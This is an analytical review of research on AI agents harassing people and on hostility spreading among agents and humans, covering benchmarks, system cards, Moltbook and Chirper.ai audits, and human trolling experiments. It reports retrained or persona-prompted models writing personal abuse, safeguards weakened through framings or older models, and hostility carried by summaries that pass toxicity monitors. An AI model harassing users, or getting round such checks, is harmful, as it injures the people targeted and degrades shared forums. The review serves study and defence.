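The victims in the benchmark were also models, and in the planning set-ups they reasoned about how to avoid or appease the harasser. A person can block an account, report it or log off. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that models in simulated discussions tend not to stay silent, so a simulated victim probably gives a harasser more replies to work with than most people would. The success rate also measures only whether the model wrote abuse, not whether a real person would have read it or been hurt by it.

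Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty, because language models can over-flag comments that contain "you", as Yue and Vance found, and harassers use that word often. Padhi and colleagues also had two trained annotators label a sample of the conversations and answer questions adapted from personality research, such as whether the harasser was seeking prestige. The annotators answered yes to that question for 94% of the sampled conversations from retrained Llama with hostile dialogue. The researchers call such patterns narcissistic, which reasonably describes the messages but is not evidence that the model has a personality disorder.

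None of these doubts seems large enough to overturn the main result for retrained models. A judge would have to be wrong about most conversations for the true figure to be a minority rather than 96%, and the fall in Llama's refusals to about 1% also supports the result. The lower figures, for models given only a role and a goal, are much less reliable.

### What is known about current models

Both models in the benchmark are old, and no published test appears to measure how often a current leading model refuses to harass a particular person over a long exchange. The closest evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, but the tests in them mix harassment with other things.

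OpenAI used to report harassment separately. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives "harassment/threatening" scores on deliberately difficult prompts, where 1 means that no response broke the rules. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.653 and the October version scored 0.706. On non-violent hate, the October version scored 0.853. The prompts came from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often ChatGPT went along with ordinary requests for abuse.

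In July 2026, OpenAI merged harassment into its "hate" category to remove overlaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 on the merged category, compared with 0.808 for the older GPT-5.1 on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores of 0.982 for a version of Sol released for ChatGPT a month later and 0.965 for the smaller Luna. The improvement since GPT-5.1 is substantial, but the merged score can't show whether it extends to plain personal insults. A model could become very good at refusing racial slurs and still be willing to tell a stranger that everybody despises him, the gap that Padhi and colleagues reported.

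The July card includes one separate figure for harassment. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final response, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This rate is reassuring about ordinary use, but hardly any ordinary users ask for harassment, so it is weak evidence of how the model responds when someone does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed Sol in every safety evaluation and was more resistant to jailbreaks. Part of the jailbreak finding is based on a fixed set of prompts covering biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, which leaves out most harassment.

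Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model did not help with 99.53% of harmful requests on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, and 94.67% without those instructions. The lower figure is probably the better guide for agents, because most connect to a model directly and their operators write the instructions. However, it leaves out other safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set in long conversations, and that it was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. They did not find these problems to be pervasive, but both are relevant to agents, because a persona file is a framing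 and an agent's conversations can go on for weeks.

A determined operator can get around the newest models' better refusals by using an older model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is free to download and can run on a good home computer, and its developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

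## How hostility passes from one agent to another

In Padhi and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini became far more likely to harass when its context included hostile dialogue, which the researchers supplied. On a forum, other agents can supply it, because anything one agent posts may end up in another agent's context. The tendency to write hostile comments after seeing them is called contagion. People show it too, but the mechanism between agents is simpler and easier to test.

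### From a post to a reply

Suppose somebody on the bakers' forum calls everyone who owns a bread machine a fraud. An agent that fetches the thread will have that insult in its context when it writes its reply. The model doesn't change, so the effect would end with that run if the agent kept no notes and never saw the thread again.

In practice the effect can last longer. The agent's reply stays in the thread, where other agents will read it, as will the same agent if it returns. If the agent saves notes on the argument, those notes may affect its later replies to others who had no part in it.

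Simulated agents respond to what a post says, not just to how widely it has spread. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), agents with individual profiles took a hostile stance 98–100% of the time on three hateful posts and never on a harmless one, with the same population and network each time. However, the comparison is weak because it included only one harmless post. The simulation also predicted how toxic the conversation would become less accurately than a simpler model with a built-in rule about toxicity.

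A slower route is training, since developers may train future models on what agents post today. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) retrained a model on 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.366 to 0.187 in the strongest version. An equal amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 0.214, so agents' posts reduced truthfulness about as much as people's did. The researchers did not test whether the model became more hostile.

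### Two runs that differ in one prompt

Testing whether a hostile message causes later hostility requires comparing the same conversation with and without it. This is impossible on a live platform but fairly easy in a simulation. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in simulation, using 200 posts from Reddit's politics forum. The study left out any post that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

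For each post, the researchers ran a simulated thread twice, telling the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. In both runs, they told the other agents only to behave as engaged users, and they kept the order of replies and the random seed for generating text the same. They then averaged the toxicity scores of the other agents' messages in each run and subtracted the constructive run's average from the hostile run's. Since the runs differed only in the first agent's prompt, a positive result means that its hostility made the other agents more toxic.

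Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a chain of four messages, with the whole conversation visible, the later agents' toxicity scores averaged 0.269 after a hostile reply and 0.001 after a constructive one. The most toxic 5% of their messages scored at least 0.93, so the 0.269 average combines some very hostile replies with much milder ones.

The researchers tested seven layouts built from four basic shapes: the chain, a tree, a tree with extra links between its branches, and a wide tree in which each message received five replies. In the three branching shapes, the hostile agent replied either once or several times.

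| Shape of the conversation | Rise in toxicity, one hostile reply | Rise in toxicity, several hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | not tested |
| Tree | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with extra links | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide tree | 0.025 | 0.060 |

The rise was statistically significant in all seven. Repeated hostility had two to five times the effect of a single hostile reply, and the effect was weaker where many other agents were talking. Real agent forums look more like the wide tree than the chain. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.8% of comments on Moltbook reply directly to the original post, so the chain result is probably a poor guide to the effect of one rude comment there.

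### Hostility that survives a summary

Wang and colleagues also tested agents with memory. Each later agent received only a running summary of the thread and the message it was answering. In the hostile runs, the summaries had an average toxicity of 0.085 and none reached 0.5, so a monitor with that cut-off would have flagged none of them. The replies that followed still averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive runs.

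The researchers call this "memory laundering". They measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap, which is the difference in toxicity between the two runs, counting only replies written after a summary that passed the check. The gap here was 0.140. In their example, a summary says that a discussion has become heated and that participants disagree strongly. The summary leaves out the insults but still describes a fight, so a model that continues from it may write more hostile replies. Somebody could plant such summaries on purpose to split a community, but in this experiment they arose from ordinary summarising.

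Some of that gap must have come from the previous message, which the agents could still see. When the researchers hid it, the gap fell to 0.097, while the average rise in toxicity fell much further, to 0.012. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because every summary passed the check and both should therefore be averages over much the same replies. The 0.012 looks too low. The paper also reports that the top 5% of replies scored at least 0.678, so the average would be at least 0.034 even if all the others scored zero. Summaries probably do carry hostility, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

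The summarising instructions may also have made the problem worse, because they asked for "the key points and tone" of the discussion. A summary of the key points alone might pass on less hostility. The gap also varied by model, and with Llama 3.1 8B it was only 0.015 even before the researchers tried to reduce it.

### The Chirper.ai audit

Chirper.ai is a social network that opened in 2023 where every account is an agent. People write a persona for each agent and leave it to post, comment and follow others. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) collected 10.4 million posts and comments from about 75,000 of these agents and analysed the roughly 8 million in English. Two models, Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written more than 80% of the site's content, so its findings describe models that are now very old.

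The researchers defined a stimulus as a post that an agent commented on, and a response as the comment. They called either one toxic if its Detoxify score was in the top 10% of scores on the site. They report that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 led to the same findings.

Agents were more likely to write toxic comments after toxic posts. The probability that an agent had written at least one toxic comment rose with the number of posts it had answered, reaching 1 at about 150 posts. When only toxic posts were counted, the probability levelled off at about 50 posts. The degree of toxicity seemed to matter less, since the most toxic 5% of posts had no measurably stronger effect than the next 5%.

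The rise with cumulative exposure is weaker evidence of contagion than it seems, because the curve would climb even without contagion. Each stimulus is by definition a post that the agent commented on, so each one is also another chance to write something toxic. If an agent had a constant 2% chance of being toxic in any comment, whatever it read, the probability that it had written at least one toxic comment would be 64% by its 50th comment and 95% by its 150th.

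The correlations have a similar problem, because more active agents have higher counts of every kind. The number of toxic comments an agent wrote on toxic posts had a correlation of 0.749 with the number of toxic posts it answered, and the equivalent correlation for harmless posts was 0.745. The difference between toxic and harmless posts in the exposure curves is better evidence, because activity alone doesn't explain it.

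#### Induced and spontaneous toxicity

Coppolillo and colleagues calculated two rates for each agent, to separate toxicity that follows provocation from toxicity that doesn't:

- Influence-driven toxic response rate = toxic comments on toxic posts ÷ toxic posts the agent commented on
- Spontaneous toxic response rate = toxic comments on harmless posts ÷ all of the agent's toxic comments

Across agents, the two rates were strongly negatively correlated (−0.814). The researchers conclude that some agents mostly react to toxic posts while others are toxic unprompted. They suggest limiting what the reactive agents read and filtering what the others write.

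The idea is sensible, but the formulas themselves produce some of that correlation. For example, two agents might each comment on ten toxic posts and write four toxic comments on harmless posts. If the first agent writes two toxic comments on the toxic posts, its induced rate is 20% (2 of 10) and its spontaneous rate is 67% (4 of 6). If the second writes eight, its induced rate is 80% (8 of 10) and its spontaneous rate is 33% (4 of 12). The second agent looks much less spontaneous, although both wrote the same number of toxic comments on harmless posts.

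#### Why the audit can't establish a cause

Nobody outside Chirper.ai knows what its agents read, because the site doesn't document how it chooses which posts to show them. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to infer what each agent read from the accounts it followed, but these had no meaningful relationship to what the agent liked or commented on. An agent may have read hundreds of hostile posts without answering any, so a "spontaneous" insult could be a delayed reaction to something the data doesn't include.

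The agents also chose which posts to answer, so one with a quarrelsome persona might have sought out quarrels. Its persona would then explain both the toxic posts it answered and its own toxic comments. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the personas of agents that wrote toxic comments, and it judged that about 68% did not explicitly ask for toxic content. Direct instructions are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the toxicity. But a persona file can be combative without asking for a personal attack, as Rathbun's was.

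### A second look at the same site

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 32,000 Chirper.ai agents and 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. It counts a post as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.5, and by that measure 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post. In Coppolillo and colleagues' data, 61% of agents had written a toxic comment. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since Coppolillo and colleagues' top-10% rule labels a tenth of the content toxic even if little of it is hostile.

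Hashemi and Macy also examined whether toxic agents followed one another. They measured assortativity, which is 0 when accounts link without regard to toxicity and 1 when they link only to accounts of the same type (toxic or non-toxic). It was 0.064 for the agents, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When they counted only accounts with at least four toxic posts as toxic, it was 0.100 for agents and at least 0.200 for people. If hostility spread strongly along follow links, toxic agents should cluster more tightly than this. However, Coppolillo and colleagues found that following an account on this site may have little to do with reading it.

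Other results do suggest that agents influence each other. Posts by agents that followed one another became about six times more similar over a year, and the same happened among 4,805 agents that had no persona. But all the agents may have been drifting towards a common style, which would make any two of them more alike. Hashemi and Macy found that the site's posts became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-written over time, which also fits this explanation. They describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

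The hashtag #AIRights spread to 1,833 agents, while #KillAllHumans reached only 91. #AIRights started with an agent that had 71 followers and #KillAllHumans with one that had 9, so the hostile slogan may have spread less because its first poster had fewer followers rather than because of its content.

### Conflict on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents are newer, and its public threads show which comment each reply answers. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents through about a million posts and three million comments from January 27 to February 28, 2026. They used an OpenAI model to label each text for conflict, which they defined narrowly as open antagonism towards another agent.

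Conflict was more common in threads that began with it. It appeared in 13.7% of comments on hostile posts, compared with 3.6% of comments on posts without conflict. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments contained conflict, compared with 11.1% when it was not. Most comments were still peaceful in every case.

Contagion would produce this pattern, but so would a contentious subject. A post attacking another agent's cryptocurrency scheme might draw hostile comments from the scheme's supporters, who might have been just as angry at a polite version. The comparison has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' second run.

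Labels from a language model are another reason for doubt. Yue and Vance compared model labels with human ones on several collections of conversations. The model labels made contagion appear stronger in one set of Reddit threads and weaker in a large set of news comments, and they reversed the apparent effect in a set of dialogues. MoltNet's increases are large enough that labelling errors probably don't account for all of them, but there is little reason to trust the exact ratios.

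#### Disengagement or just silence

Feng and colleagues also looked at direct replies to hostile comments. Most hostile comments received no replies, and the replies were mostly neutral. The researchers interpret this as agents withdrawing from conflict instead of escalating it, and contrast it with Reddit, where comments are much more likely than posts to contain conflict.

Silence is normal on Moltbook, however. In the same data, 65.6% of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most authors never returned to their own threads. An agent that ignores an insult may ignore compliments just as often. To show that agents avoid hostility, the researchers would need to compare reply rates for hostile and friendly comments of similar age and position. The finding that agents rarely escalate is better supported, whatever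 the reason.

Agents don't seem to do much to restrain each other either. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing a flood of token-trading spam and counted the 305 that were complaints as norm enforcement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of norm enforcement and concluded that agents on Moltbook meet little resistance when they spread toxic content. The two findings can be reconciled, because complaining about a cluttered feed is different from defending somebody under attack.

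Hostility was fairly rare on the site. Brach and colleagues found that anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03% of their collection. *When Agents Talk* reports a far higher toxic share, 3.7%, but its toxic category includes demeaning language that need not sound angry. Zhang and colleagues found that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as large numbers of agents joined. The drop could be contagion, but newcomers with a more negative tone would have lowered the average even if no existing agent had changed.

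### The people behind the accounts

Any finding about Moltbook's agents depends on how many of its accounts were acting on their own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person's prompts will make those intervals less regular. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, Li judged 15.3% autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between.

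This is the Tsinghua study that came up in the argument over Rathbun. Its 54.8% is the share of accounts, not posts, for which people probably influenced when the text appeared. It doesn't show that people wrote the text.

A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook offered a partial check. It logged every agent out, so people had to reconnect them by hand. Irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site came back. Zhang and colleagues add that activity followed the working day in North America and Europe.

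The timing test can still misclassify an autonomous agent as human-run. Some agents run on a strict schedule but post only if they find something to say, so their posts will be irregular even without human intervention. Li tested promotional wording and similar cues and found no significant link between an account's content and its timing, so the content can't establish which accounts were autonomous and which were human-run.

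Shared ownership is a more serious problem for measuring contagion. If one person runs both the account that posts an insult and the accounts that join in, hostility will seem to spread through the thread even if no agent has influenced another. According to Li, about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in his data before the site intervened. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. Feng and colleagues have owner information for 35.3% of their agents, so they could at least test whether the pattern remains after excluding pairs that share an owner.

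Some results hold even if humans were involved. If a person writes the first insult and an autonomous agent replies with another, hostility has still passed to an agent, so only the replying account has to be autonomous. Claims that agents became hostile by themselves are much weaker. Li traced six of Moltbook's most widely shared phenomena, including anti-human manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

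### Reminders and operating rules

The easiest remedy is to have an agent consider the harm a post might do before posting it. Hashemi and Macy's version, Chain of Social Thought, adds this step to the prompt. They tested it on 500 Chirper.ai agents that had posted toxic content, asking each whether it would share one of its own toxic posts again. The half given the extra step were 43% less willing to do so.

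The researchers describe the result as intention rather than action, and saying no to a question is easier than behaving differently for a month. The question also involved judging one finished post, whereas an agent in an argument has to write a reply to a hostile thread. Still, the reminder, used as a step in a procedure, may work better than a line in a persona file about being kind.

Evidence for cautious operating rules is weaker. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Of the four agents with modified operating rules, two could post freely and two had to check every action for accuracy, safety and validity first. One agent in each pair kept its memory between sessions, and the other started afresh.

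The closest the researchers came to measuring toxicity was counting phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" relative to the number of sentences. The rate was 4.8% and 7.0% for the cautious agents, 5.8% and 6.3% for the free ones, and 10.8% for an agent with OpenClaw's default rules. The modified files seem to have made agents less argumentative, but the caution wasn't the cause, since the free agents changed just as much. With only one agent in each condition, even that difference could be chance.

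The persona file had a far larger effect. An agent with a contrarian persona scored 32.7%, compared with 7.7% for one with an agreeable persona. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that only about 6% of posts on Moltbook clearly matched their author's stated interests. The studies measured different things, and a persona may have little effect on what an agent talks about but a large effect on how it argues, which is what matters for trolling. Disagreement isn't necessarily hostile, since an agent can be contrary and still polite.

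### Watching what agents read

Coppolillo and colleagues propose tracking how much toxic content an agent sees, so that a platform can isolate heavily exposed agents before they turn hostile. They did not test this proposal, but they showed that the number of toxic posts an agent had replied to could predict, with about 87% accuracy, whether it had ever written a toxic comment. Guessing "yes" for every agent would have been right 61% of the time.

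That is an improvement, but it isn't an early warning, because the prediction appears to use each agent's whole record, including toxic posts it answered after its first toxic comment. The prediction may also be detecting busy agents, which is the same problem that makes the exposure curve unreliable. A useful test would use only what an agent had read up to a given day to predict its behaviour in the following week, and check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based on a simple count of its comments. The agent's operator is better placed than an outside researcher to monitor it this way, because the operator's software can log every post the agent fetches.

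### Cleaning text before the agent saves it

Wang and colleagues' remedies have the best evidence because they tested them with the same paired runs. They compared two remedies, rewriting hostile messages before storing them and rewriting summaries afterwards, and applied each only to text that scored above 0.5. With Llama, they also tried combining the two and retraining the model to prefer the replies it had written in the constructive runs. The table gives the average rise in toxicity and the gap that remained after clean-looking summaries.

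| What the researchers cleaned | GPT-4o mini: rise | GPT-4o mini: gap | Llama: rise | Llama: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Finished summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| Messages, before storage | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Messages and summaries | not tested | not tested | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Messages and summaries, plus retraining | not tested | not tested | 0.006 | 0.001 |

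With GPT-4o mini, cleaning the messages before summarising them removed nearly all of the gap. Rewriting the finished summaries left more than half of it, because most of the summaries that carried hostility scored too low to trigger a rewrite. The researchers therefore recommend cleaning the messages first.

The Llama results support that advice less clearly. Cleaning messages reduced the overall rise more, but cleaning summaries reduced the gap slightly more, though the gap was small to begin with. Replacing hostile messages with a placeholder left a rise of only 0.003 with GPT-4o mini, but a very similar filter left a rise of 0.061 with Llama. An operator using a newer model would have to test the options again.

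The results also cover only toxicity, not whether the agents became worse at following a discussion. An agent that never sees an insult can't report it or notice that somebody needs help. OpenClaw automatically compresses older parts of a session when the context fills up, so an operator who wants to follow the advice would have to filter threads as the agent fetches them, and sarcasm and polite provocation would still get through.

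## How hostile comments draw other people in

On forums that people share with AI agents, people read the agents' insults too. Results from simulated threads may not apply to them, because people can lose their tempers, worry about their reputations or close the page. But the idea that hostility spreads among people is older than AI agents. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2017 that ordinary people, not just a few habitual trolls, will troll when circumstances prompt it.

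An agent that posts hostile comments could draw almost any reader into trolling if reading such comments is enough to make ordinary people troll. If trolling comes mainly from personality, the agent would mostly provoke people who were already looking for a fight.

### A hard quiz and three nasty comments

Cheng and colleagues recruited 667 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person took a quiz designed to change their mood and then joined an online discussion. Everyone had five minutes to answer 15 questions of the same types, but half got easy versions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY" (happy), and half got hard ones, such as "DEANYON" (annoyed). They then saw their score compared with an "average" of eight correct answers, which the researchers had made up. People with the easy quiz got 11.2 right on average, and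 people with the hard one got 1.9. On a mood questionnaire where higher scores mean a worse mood, the easy-quiz group then scored 12.2 and the hard-quiz group 40.8.

Next, everyone read a short article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton rather than Bernie Sanders in the 2016 primaries, and had to leave at least one comment. Each thread already had three comments, which were measured in half of the threads and trolling in the rest. One trolling comment called Clinton a "Wall Street sellout" and mocked the article's author as a role model for her daughter. Participants could also read and answer comments from earlier participants. To keep one bad-tempered person from skewing the results, the researchers ran eight separate copies of the thread for each combination of quiz and opening comments, with about 21 people in each copy.

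Two raters then labelled all 791 comments without knowing which condition each came from. The table gives the share they judged to be trolling.

| | Measured opening comments | Trolling opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Being in a bad mood and seeing trolling comments in a thread each made people more likely to troll, and together they nearly doubled the rate of trolling. The bad mood had a slightly larger effect, raising the odds of trolling by 89%, compared with 68% for the trolling comments. There was no clear evidence that either one strengthened the other's effect.

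The 35% in the mildest condition is far too high to be the normal rate of trolling on a forum. The raters counted any comment that was offensive, irrelevant or designed to draw an angry response as trolling, whether or not the writer meant it that way, so they included an off-topic remark about Ted Cruz's chances of becoming president. Participants also had to comment, whereas someone who finds three nasty comments under an article on a real site can leave, and those who stay to write may differ from those who leave. The differences between the conditions are more trustworthy than the rates, because the researchers assigned people to conditions without regard to their character.

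Those differences also include the influence of earlier participants on later ones, who saw any comments already added as well as the three planted ones. The experiment therefore measured how three hostile opening comments affect a whole thread. It covered only one article, on a subject that was already making people angry in 2016.

### Flagged comments on CNN.com

For their follow-up, Cheng and colleagues analysed 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. They treated a comment as trolling if another user had flagged it as abusive, which was true of 3.5% of comments.

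The researchers first matched discussions by topic, length and day of the week. When the first comment was flagged, 3.1% of later comments by other people were flagged too, compared with 1.7% when it was not. When the first three comments were all flagged, the figure was 7.1%. An inflammatory article could have caused both the early flags and the later ones, so the researchers also compared reply chains under the same article. In chains that began with a flagged comment, 9.6% of later comments were flagged, compared with 5.9% in other chains.

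The risk also rose with the number of hostile comments. If none of the first four comments in a chain had been flagged, a newcomer who wrote the fifth had a 2% chance of being flagged. The chance was 7% after one flagged comment and 49% after four. When only one of the four had been flagged, the fifth was more likely to be flagged if that comment came immediately before it. The subject probably explains part of the 49%, since a chain that starts with four abusive comments is likely to be about something that makes people furious.

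People carried some of this hostility into other discussions. Among users with clean records, those flagged in one discussion had a 4.6% chance of being flagged in the next, compared with 2.1% for similar users who had not been flagged. The association was much weaker for taking part in a chain where somebody else was flagged, at 2.2% against 1.7%.

However, flags are an imperfect measure of contagion. A reader who reports one comment may also report others near it, so flags could cluster even if hostility did not spread. The experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that hostile comments cause more hostile comments. The CNN data are useful mainly because they show that the pattern isn't limited to paid participants annoyed by a quiz.

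### Personality or circumstances

A rival view is that trolls are a particular kind of person. Psychologists have long linked trolling to "dark" traits such as psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). According to *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2026), most of these studies found the strongest and most consistent link with psychopathy.

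Cheng and colleagues tested the two explanations by trying to predict which CNN comments would be flagged. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen flagged comment above a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that used only the preceding comments scored 0.74, one that used only the writer's past record scored 0.66, and one that used all the information scored 0.78. They concluded that trolling is more situational than innate.

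That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had already removed banned users and anyone whose comments had all been deleted. Personality is most likely to matter for those users. The researchers also point out that 26% of flagged comments came from users with no earlier flags, but every habitual troll has a first flagged comment, and some long-standing trolls would look like first offenders because the data begins in December 2012.

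Cerulli and colleagues had 114 Reddit users fill in a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits and a 13-item one on their own trolling. They also collected about 57,000 of the users' Reddit comments, with consent, and scored their toxicity with Perspective API. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, neither dark traits nor self-reported trolling correlated significantly with the median toxicity of a person's comments.

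Questionnaire scores for trolling and psychopathy did correlate with how often people admitted to posting uncivil comments (0.37 and 0.34, respectively). Some of the earlier evidence for a troll personality may therefore come from asking the same people about both their character and their conduct, since people who are willing to describe themselves as ruthless may also be willing to admit to being rude.

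But the study can't rule out a smaller link. With 114 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.31 to 0.34. A smaller value is quite plausible. Self-reported incivility correlated moderately with measured toxicity, and if traits correlate moderately with self-reported incivility, the implied correlation between traits and measured toxicity is only about 0.1.

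The median is also a poor way to find trolls. Someone who is polite in nine comments and vicious in the tenth has much the same median as someone who is polite in all ten. Cerulli and colleagues tried other measures, including severe toxicity and attacks on identity, and again no link with a dark trait remained after statistical correction. But their volunteers had agreed to let researchers read their comments and averaged only about 1.3 on a six-point scale of sadism, so the sample had too few sadists to show much about how sadists behave.

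The two studies don't really contradict each other. Random assignment spreads personalities evenly across conditions, so the quiz experiment could show that circumstances matter without measuring how much personality matters. Cheng and colleagues accept that both contribute to trolling. Trolling can spread if a large share of people are susceptible, and a handful of unusual participants could not have produced a rise from 35% to 68%.

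### How a thread sours

The CNN figures compare threads that began well with threads that began badly. *The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025) looks at what happens further down a thread, using about 3.1 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. The tweets were posts by 13 women journalists who had large followings and had often been targeted by attackers, and the replies to those posts. Two annotators labelled roughly 5,000 replies per journalist as coming from an attacker, a supporter or a bystander. A model trained on those labels classified the rest, and it matched the human labels about 82% of the time.

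Early in a conversation, attackers' replies were the most toxic by Perspective's scores. One account posted the same insult six times in less than three minutes. As the replies got deeper, supporters became scarce, the share of bystanders grew and people answered each other faster. Attackers and bystanders both became more toxic, and in the later stages bystanders were more toxic than attackers. The researchers suggest that attackers may incite bystanders.

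Many of the people drawn into hostility had taken a side from the start, but the labels obscure this. A reply counted as supportive only if it was not toxic, and a toxic reply counted as a bystander's if it was neither about the journalist's topic nor aimed at her. Suppose a man calls a journalist a liar and a reader politely defends her. If he then insults the reader and the reader calls him an idiot, that last reply counts as a bystander's, even though the reader began as a supporter. About a third of the attackers and supporters were later labeled bystanders, either in this way or because they drifted off the subject, and the researchers think that many of them were attacking each other.

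Averaging by depth can also mislead, because few conversations get 15 replies deep, and the ones that do may have been quarrels from the start. The average would then rise with depth even if nobody became ruder. Another reason for caution is that Yue and Vance found a classifier's errors can make deep replies look more toxic than people think they are, although they tested different models.

The journalists also typically waited about a day longer to post again after a post on which more than 80% of the replies were attacks. When attackers wrote fewer than 20% of the replies, the delay was about the same as after no attacks, a median of 46 hours. The researchers call the longer delay a chilling effect but acknowledge that news events and editors' schedules could also affect it.

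#### Whether hostility makes threads longer

If hostile comments draw people in, hostile threads should be longer. The evidence from GitHub is mixed. An earlier study by Imran and colleagues compared 202 toxic conversations with 696 non-toxic ones and found a median of 11 comments in the toxic ones and 6 in the others. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) repeated the comparison on 124,757 conversations from 340 projects and found medians of 4 and 3.

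Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. More than a fifth of the conversations in the earlier study were toxic, compared with 0.76% in the larger one, so the earlier sample can't have been typical of GitHub. The larger study did find a wider gap among long conversations. The longest quarter of toxic conversations had at least 8 comments each, compared with at least 5 for the longest quarter of non-toxic ones.

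Even a clear difference in length between toxic and non-toxic conversations would be hard to interpret. A long conversation gives more people the chance to be rude, so length could cause toxicity rather than result from it. Maintainers can also lock a heated conversation, which ends it early and would hide any tendency for hostility to prolong it.

Rahman and colleagues found a stronger pattern in who was commenting. Outsiders to a project wrote 44% of all comments but 58% of those in toxic conversations. Conversations were most often toxic (1.12%) when project contributors wrote between 40% and 60% of the comments, and least often (0.21%) when contributors wrote all of them. Toxicity was also more common in conversations with longer chains of participants mentioning one another by name. It rose from 0.71% of conversations with no such chain to 3.11% of those with a chain of four or more,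 though the last figure is based on only 8 toxic conversations out of 257. The results are still consistent with findings from Twitter, where much of the hostility seems to come from two camps replying to each other.

### Taking the hostile posts away

A more direct test of contagion is to remove hostile posts from people's feeds and see whether they become less hostile. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In the summer of 2022 they persuaded 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that could change what appeared on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension's description mentioned improving the user experience but not toxicity.

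For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks, it hid every post and comment that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify from 391 of them, usually within half a second and without leaving an obvious gap. The other 351 people saw their feeds as usual. The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms served, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. It didn't work on phones, so the researchers estimate that it hid only 4.4% of what participants would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

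The average toxicity score of people's own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, relative to the usual level. It did not change significantly on YouTube. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and still report in the abstract that what users wrote became less toxic.

People also used the platforms less. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, saw 27% fewer advertisements there and opened fewer comment sections on both Facebook and Twitter. Their time on Twitter did not fall significantly. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing.

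A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that curiosity can draw people into threads they dislike. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. Participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, but found a post with swearing more entertaining. Rage bait, which is content made to anger people, presumably exploits this curiosity. The curiosity also gives hostile posts an advantage when platforms rank posts by engagement.

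#### What might have made people more polite

Hiding hostile posts could reduce hostility in at least two ways. People might come to see rudeness as less normal, or they might have fewer insults to answer. The extension hid a toxic post together with its visible replies, so a participant who would have joined the argument did not see it.

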